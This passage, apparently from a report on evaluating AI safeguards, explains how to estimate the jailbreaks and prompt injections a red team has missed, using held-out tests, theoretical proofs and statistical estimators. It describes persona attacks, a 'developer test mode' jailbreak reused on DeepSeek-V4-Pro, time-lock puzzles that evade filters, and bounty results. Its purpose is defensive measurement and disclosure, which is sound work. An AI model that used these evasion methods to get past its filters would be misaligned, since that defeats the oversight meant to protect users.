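At first, training helped against both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Between strengths 4 and 16, the score on the familiar attack rose by 17 points while the average on unfamiliar attacks fell by almost 5. A developer who tested only the familiar attack would have thought the classifier was still improving. Training on two types of attack hardly helped, raising the best held-out average from 50.7 to 50.9. Kang and colleagues say that their test does not guarantee robustness against all conceivable attacks.

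*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) later formally defined an unforeseen adversary as one that can make every change the defender trained against, plus others. For the pharmacy, that could be a customer who can send photographs as well as text when the team had prepared only for text.

### Held-out results for language models

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With random splits, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912, so the classifier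 rated the harmless prompt as more suspicious about 20 times as often.

The classifier may have partly learned what each dataset looked like. A similar classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Seven standard remedies did not close the gap.

Fomin also left out whole categories, which is closer to holding out an attack family. These are the accuracies:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
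|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The size of the drop depends on what remains in the training data. The two datasets of plain harmful requests were very similar, so training on either one prepared the classifier for the other. Training on one jailbreak dataset apparently helped little with the other, since the drop was hardly larger when both were removed than when only one was. A team that reports a small drop should therefore also report how similar the held-out attacks were to those in the training data.

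Some defences carry over to new attacks much better. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales parts of a model's attention mechanism, rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone. Adding two families of jailbreak to its training raised that only to 96.6%. *Snare* (2026), a defence against gibberish suffixes, also cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4% and of PAIR from 17% to 6%. For attempts to extract a system prompt, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out four attack families, one at a time, and still detected 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms.

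These successes may depend on what the attacks had in common. All attempts to extract a system prompt have the same goal, so a detector can learn to recognize that goal regardless of the method. Jailbreak examples barely improved *AttentionSwitch*, which suggests that it responds to the harmful request they contain. It might do worse against an attack that hides the request itself, for example in a metaphor.

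New wording alone can greatly reduce a guard model's performance. In tests of ten guard models, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% fall in performance on novel prompts. It suggests that the models' training data may have included the public test prompts.

A held-out test can't show how a defence would handle an unknown technique, because somebody had already discovered and named the held-out family. Its results apply to a new family only if that family resembles the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble each other. A technique may stay undiscovered for years because it is unlike the rest. Fomin adds that a small drop doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who adapt.

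The pharmacy can leave encodings out of its own filter's training, but not out of the training of the model it rents. If it tests the whole assistant, the model may refuse Base64 because its developer had prepared for it, which would make the drop in performance look too small. A small drop is therefore much harder to interpret than a large one, which is clear evidence that a defence depends on having seen the attack.

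### Proofs that some attack exists

Theorists have tried to show that no amount of testing could prove a model safe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the text a model produces as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the bad component and α is its share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a sentence that is typical of the bad component is evidence that the text comes from it, so the model gives that component more weight when it continues. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are roughly:

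α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

β is a lower bound on the average evidence each sentence adds. The odds grow exponentially, so a prompt with this many sentences is enough:

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

ε is how far the model's behaviour score may remain from the bad component's. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a share of one in a billion takes three sentences to bring out. At one in a billion billion it takes five. Making bad behaviour vastly rarer therefore protects the model only slightly.

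Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family. They used a copy of Llama 2 13B, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad component. Prompts sampled from it made the normal chat model behave badly too after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. The behaviours tested were traits and opinions, such as disagreeableness, not help with weapons.

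The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of the behaviour, though people often summarise it as saying that some prompt can elicit any behaviour that has one. It assumes that the model divides into components that each further sentence helps to tell apart, and that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract the true components from a real model to check this. The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, so it doesn't establish that the model would write a long and correct set of instructions.

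The theorem's proof always builds its prompt the same way, by adding more and more text typical of the bad component, which is close to a persona attack. So even where the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't imply an endless variety of attacks. It rules out a guarantee that no prompt works on the model, but a complete list of the kinds of prompt that work could still be possible.

It also applies only to the model itself. A deployment can limit prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues suggest as a possible guardrail, and add filters that don't share the model's weaknesses. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that filters have limits too. One of their proofs uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until a computer has done a set amount of work. A large model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instructions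 inside, but a much faster filter doesn't. The filter can't block every puzzle either, because a puzzle can be disguised as innocent text.

The proof shows that such a model could exist, not that any model on the market is one, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, including a theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their result for output filters applies where harm is hard to recognise, and they note that a filter is trivial to build otherwise. These results don't affect a safeguard that keeps the secret away from the model, such as a login for the pharmacy's customer records.

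Limits on attempts also change the problem, because a working prompt may exist but be hard to find. Suppose one in a million of the prompts a thief would try gets dangerous advice from the assistant, and the pharmacy suspends an account after 40 tries. If the tries are independent, one account has a 0.004% chance of success. A thief with 10,000 accounts has a 33% chance, so the limit works only if the pharmacy makes new accounts hard to get. The limit gives no protection once someone posts a working prompt online, since anyone who copies it needs only one try.

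## Estimating the attacks a test has missed

A red team's results contain some evidence about the attacks it missed. Ecologists and software testers have long used such evidence to estimate how many species or defects they have yet to find, and a red team can apply the same formulas to its jailbreaks. But the formulas assume that future observations will come from the same source as past ones, and attackers violate this assumption by looking for whatever the red team overlooked. The estimates therefore work better for new wordings and combinations than for new techniques.

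### No successes in a random sample

Suppose a share p of all the variants in a stated space would work, and the team runs n of them at random. The chance that none works is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

No successes in 1,000 draws is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. In a space of 100 million variants, roughly the minimum size of FAR.AI's, up to 300,000 attacks could work. If the team ran 100,000 variants without a success, up to 3,000 could still work. If exactly one variant worked, the team would have to run 95 million to have a 95% chance of including it.

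The bound is looser for any one part of the space. Timm and colleagues spread their 1,000 random variants evenly over 23 core strategies, or about 43 each. Zero successes in 43 draws is consistent with a success rate of up to 6.7%, so one core strategy could succeed far more often than the overall bound.

The calculation also assumes that the team recognises every success. If its judge and filters miss half of the working variants, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

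A larger problem is that real attackers don't choose at random. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the variants that FAR.AI's expert wrote were about 26 times as likely to be universal jailbreaks as the random ones. If the same ratio held for a model at the 0.3% limit, nearly 8% of the expert's variants would work, and the expert would need about 13 tries to find one. The expert's 500 variants also failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rate near 8% is very unlikely for this expert's fixed attacks. That result is weak evidence about other experts or about attacks that adapt.

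### From an empty sample to a minimum price

FAR.AI uses this bound to estimate an attacker's financial costs. It divides N, the number of variants in the pool, by W, the number expected to pass its tests. If no variant works, W is close to zero and the estimated cost approaches infinity. Timm and colleagues therefore set W to 3, because a pool that contains three working variants on average still has a 5% chance of containing none. With 1,000 variants, the attacker would try about 333 for each success.

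The minimum cost is the number of variants multiplied by the cost of testing each one. At a hypothetical $0.05 per attempt, testing 333 variants with eight attempts each would cost 333 × 8 × $0.05, or about $133, if no near-misses needed further testing.

Screening variants cheaply, instead of giving every variant the full test, cuts the typical estimate for Grok 4.5 from $925 to $164. FAR.AI's published minimum is about $14,200 whichever method the attacker uses, which is further evidence that it measures the size of the search rather than the strength of the safeguards.

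Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least the minimum. This claim is too strong because the formula gives an average cost. Even if only 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100 tried, at less than a third of the average cost.

### Types that appear only once

When a test does find successful attacks, the team can sort them into types and count how many types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing, is:

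chance that the next success is a new type ≈ s/n

Here s is the number of types that appear exactly once and n is the total number of successes. If 12 of a team's 200 successes are each the only example of their type, the chance is 12/200, or 6%.

For 12 of the 200 successes, no other success is of the same type. Each of the 12 would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 199, so 6% of the successes would have been new in this sense. The denominator has to be the number of successes, not the number of types. If the 200 successes fall into 32 types, dividing 12 by 32 gives 37.5%, which is the share of types seen only once.

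Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, applied the formula to software releases in July. They treat each beta-test report as a random draw from future users, so the result estimates the share of users who will encounter a defect that no tester reported. They call it an upper bound because it counts every defect reported only once as undiscovered, which tends to make the estimate too high.

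They checked this on simulated software with 20 equally common defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true share | Estimate at or above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% of samples |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% of samples |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% of samples |

The estimate is an upper bound only on average. With 25 reports, it was too low in 47% of the samples. A team deciding whether to release a model has only one sample, so it should add a margin before treating the estimate as an upper bound.

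Defects can also hide other defects. If the sign-in screen crashes, nobody can report what is wrong with the pages after it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this doesn't matter, because no more users can reach the hidden defects than reach the crash. Their argument holds only until someone fixes the crash. If the crash had been stopping 30% of users, all of those users could now meet defects that the estimate did not include. Repairs to a language model can have a similar effect, since attackers who find their usual method blocked will try others.

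The estimate also depends on who did the sampling. Software testers already used the formula for fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to software, and where the formula predicts what that program will find next. For a red team, the 6% is the chance that its own next success will be a new type. An automated attacker that keeps repeating one technique, as some do after training that rewards only success, might produce 200 successes with no singletons, and the estimate would then be zero because the attacker had stopped trying new techniques.

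Record-keeping can instead inflate the estimate. A bounty programme that keeps only the first report of each flaw would record each of the 32 types once, and the estimate would rise to 100%. The team therefore has to keep duplicate reports. It also has to fix its definition of a type in advance, because splitting types more finely creates more that appear only once.

When a test finds no successful attacks, the 3/n bound is the only one of these estimates that a team can still calculate. Good–Turing doesn't help because there are no successes to sort.

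### Forecasting further ahead

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect from a second trip. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, reviews and extends the methods that grew out of this question. The standard one for short forecasts is the Good–Toulmin estimator:

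new types ≈ rφ₁ − r²φ₂ + r³φ₃ − …

Here φ₁ is the number of types that appeared once, φ₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. The ratio r is the amount of further testing divided by the amount already done.

Suppose that of the 32 types, 12 appeared once, 6 appeared twice, 4 appeared three times, and 10 appeared more than ten times each. If the team continues until it has 50% more successes, r is 0.5 and the forecast is 6 − 1.5 + 0.5, or 5 new types. The ten common types barely affect the forecast, because each is weighted by at most 0.5 to the eleventh power, or about 0.0005.

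If the team instead plans three times as much further testing, r is 3, and each of those ten common types adds or subtracts at least 3¹¹, or 177,147, which makes the forecast useless. Eriksson proposes a better estimator for the middle range, but no method can forecast beyond a certain limit without further assumptions. That limit grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so each thousandfold increase in data extends it by the same amount.

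Beyond that limit, forecasters have to assume a pattern for how quickly new types become rare. If the pattern is a power law, Eriksson recommends:

new types ≈ S × ((1 + r)^α − 1), with α = φ₁/S

S is the number of types found so far. For the same team, S is 32 and α is 12/32, or 0.375. Ten times as much further testing would find about 47 new types, but the team cannot confirm from its 200 successes that the power law would still hold over that much testing.

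A developer faces this problem on a much larger scale. If it tests a model on a million conversations and users then have a billion, r is about 1,000. A simple rate may be enough for one named behaviour. If the behaviour never occurs in a million randomly chosen conversations, the 3/n bound allows a rate of up to three per million, or 300 a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. OpenAI's replays of past ChatGPT conversations produced useful forecasts of such rates for violations that it already knew how to label. These forecasts work because ordinary users keep behaving much as they did before, which isn't true of attackers who copy a newly posted jailbreak.

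Eriksson also points out that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so it is safer to treat each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as independent. Red teams have the same problem, because a tester who finds one working persona will probably try several similar ones in the same session. If 200 successes came from five testers, the team has much less evidence than 200 independent successes would provide, and it should count by tester or session.

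### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch indicates how much of the population the first catch included. Two red teams that attack the same model separately can use this method, called **capture–recapture**, on types of successful attack:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types each team found, and m is the number both found. Suppose the first team finds 40 types and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's types, so it presumably found half of all types, which makes the total 60. Together the teams found 50 (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing.

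This estimate assumes that the two teams find attack types independently, but red teams often read the same papers and forums. If their shared reading raised the overlap from 20 types to 28, the estimate would fall to about 43. The teams would have found 42 types between them, so only one would appear to be left.

Even if the teams never communicate, the estimate can be too low when some attacks are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 30 easy types that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard types that each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 30 types, and about 25 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 37, which implies that the teams missed only one or two. They actually missed about 25, nearly all of them hard. This is probably the method's most serious weakness for a red team, since the hard types are the ones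 it most needs to know about.

The teams must also agree on what counts as the same type. If they fail to recognise 5 of the 20 shared types because they use different names, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. Errors of this size are plausible, since two experts who sorted attacks for the audit of 932 papers chose the same narrow type only about 70% of the time. Both teams must attack the same version of the model too. If the developer fixes everything the first team found before the second team starts, the teams' findings will not overlap and the total cannot be estimated.

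Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method in November on AI agent actions, which can go missing from every log that should have recorded them. Theodoro estimated the number of missing actions from the overlap between incomplete logs, then compared the result with a complete record that was not used in the estimate.

The main test ran on a live system in which two logs shared the same outages. A third record showed only what had changed by the end, so it missed anything that the agent later undid. Theodoro treated the two logs as one list and the record of the end state as the other:

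missing ≈ (only in the logs × only in the end state) / in both

For the two red teams, this gives 20 × 10 / 20, or 10 again. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true number of actions. The last four rows come from recorded sessions with simulated losses.

| Setting | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Live test, logs and end state | 269 of 277 (97%) |
| Live test, the two logs alone | 10 of 277 (4%) |
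| Tool that ran many actions as one log entry | 75.9% |
| Logs that lost 12 actions at a time | 55.9% |
| Records matched by their effects, not by an exact label | 40.1% |
| Logs that lost 20% more of the actions the end state couldn't show | 18.7% |

Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned live runs because of technical faults. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the first result to about 90%, which is still far better than the others.

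Nothing in the output showed that any of the estimates had failed. In the last row, the intervals were hardly wider than when the method worked, so someone reading only the output would have trusted the estimates. Theodoro concludes that an auditor has to check the conditions by examining how the logs work. A red team would similarly have to ask how its two teams got their ideas, because it can't learn that from their results.

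The experiment also suggests that adding a third team that reads the same forums would be like adding another log with the same outages. Better pairs would be an automated attacker and a group of people, or the developer's own staff and outsiders who have never seen the staff's list. Even then, the estimate leaves out any kind of attack that neither team would try. If both teams only type, for example, the 60 don't include attacks that use photographs.

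A team can show how much the estimate depends on independence. Suppose the odds that the second team finds a type are g times as high if the first team found it as if the first team missed it. The number of missing types is then g times the simple estimate, so with g = 3 the 10 missing types become 30. In the example with easy and hard types, g is about 21, far more than most teams would allow for. The 50 types the teams found are still a reliable minimum, provided the teams matched their findings correctly.

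Direct uses of capture-recapture on jailbreaks are hard to find. The closest work that Theodoro cites is a 2026 method for estimating how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. It treats each way of examining the application as a separate catch. The audit tests the application rather than the model, and it involves no attacker adapting to a safeguard.

### Hours of human effort

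Developers often report how long people attacked a system without success. One of the largest published examples is the bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with separate classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and about 183 actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the defence was built and usually let them resubmit once after feedback.

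Anthropic estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial results.

Anthropic's finding that there was no universal jailbreak depends on where it set the threshold. Nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions in half the detail an unprotected model gave, so with a threshold of 70%, Anthropic would have counted nine universal jailbreaks. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues also think that many of the best reports exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that happened to match more of the checklist.

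Another report seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or pieces of text, after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as a classifier failure, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. A test of the whole deployment should count it, because the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

If attackers found jailbreaks at a constant rate, the 3/n bound would also apply to hours of testing. After 4,720 hours without a jailbreak, it would allow a rate of up to one per 1,570 hours. At that rate, a hundred people working forty hours a week could find two or three a week.

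The rate is unlikely to be constant, because attackers learn as they go. The 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, so they might never find an attack that takes one person 100 hours of building on earlier attempts, even though their combined hours far exceed 100. Later testing of the same two-classifier design did find jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight of that test's questions, after an average of 27 hours. The 2025 prototype may have been harder to break partly because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real product.

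Specialists can be much faster than a crowd. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute broke one model in about 10 minutes with a public attack. A model released six months later took over seven hours, around 40 times as long. On a single model, the institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. By December 2025, the institute had broken every model it had tried.

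Davies calls time to jailbreak a rough measure. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is good evidence of progress, especially since the institute's attackers were also improving. But an hour of the institute's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a newcomer's, or to an hour of its own work next year. Anyone reporting red-team hours should therefore state who the attackers were, how long the most persistent one worked and what access they had.

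With a **bounty**, the effort of finding an attack can be measured in money as well as hours. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public contest returned in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. If nobody claims a prize, the attack may cost more than the prize is worth, but skilled people may also have stayed away or kept what they found. Bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks usually require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and some researchers refuse. An unclaimed prize is therefore evidence only about the people who accepted its terms.

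### Flaws that people find after release

A developer can eventually compare its test with what happened in use. The **escape rate** is the share of flaws that people first discovered after release:

escape rate = found in use / (found before release + found in use)

If the pharmacy's red team finds 18 flaws and customers or outside researchers find 6 more in the first year, the escape rate is 6/24, or 25%. The rate includes only flaws that somebody has found and reported, so the share the team missed is probably higher. It also tends to rise as people keep looking, so models should be compared over the same period after release. Otherwise, a model released last week will nearly always seem better tested than one released last year.

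Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, distinguishes the escape rate from **remediation coverage**, the share of known flaws that a developer has fixed. Sistany warns that a developer can raise its remediation coverage by searching less, since it will then know of fewer flaws. Escape rates can be lowered in a similar way, by collecting fewer reports. If the pharmacy removed the link for reporting problems and heard about only one of the six later flaws, its escape rate would fall from 25% to about 5%. Sistany recommends publishing the scope of the search next to the ratio, which would help with escape rates too.

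A high escape rate suggests that the test should be broader, while low remediation coverage means the developer isn't acting on the failures it already knows about.

A case from May 2026 shows why the distinction matters. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak, which posed as a developer's test mode, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort.

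The team didn't need any of the estimators in this section to find this attack, because it was public and they could have rerun it before release. It is less clear whether the attack counts as an escape. People had discovered it before V4-Pro came out, but on another model, and DeepSeek may not have known about it. A developer should decide in advance how to count inherited flaws. The most useful choice is to report them separately, because missing a known attack is much less excusable than missing one that nobody had seen.

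The DeepSeek case is more serious because anyone can download the model's weights. DeepSeek can fix the next version, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

### Reports that never reach the developer

The escape rate depends on outsiders being able to report what they find. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) have programmes for reporting security flaws, those programmes exclude jailbreaks.

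In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. According to Futurism, two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak. Some developers didn't answer, and others said jailbreaks were outside their bounty programmes.

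Missing reports make a developer's escape rate look better, so a developer that ignores the reports it receives can appear to have tested more thoroughly than one that invites them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers may have a legal reason not to respond, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them.

Confidentiality also distorts the count. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbid participants from publishing their findings without consent, and Anthropic's ban applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the bounty agreement may also stop its finder from telling the other companies. The first company could then record an escape while the others record nothing. Anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic without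 signing an agreement, so Anthropic's figures for the two kinds of harm wouldn't be comparable.

The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish, and can leave findings they call minor out of the total. Publicity can inflate the figures, since a popular model attracts more attackers, and several people may report the same jailbreak under different names.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks reported for each model, their severity and how long they took to fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and so has an interest in how this system develops, but computer security has relied on a similar arrangement since 1988. If the clearing house kept repeat reports,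 its records would also provide the counts used in Good–Turing estimation, from a much wider group of attackers than any one red team.
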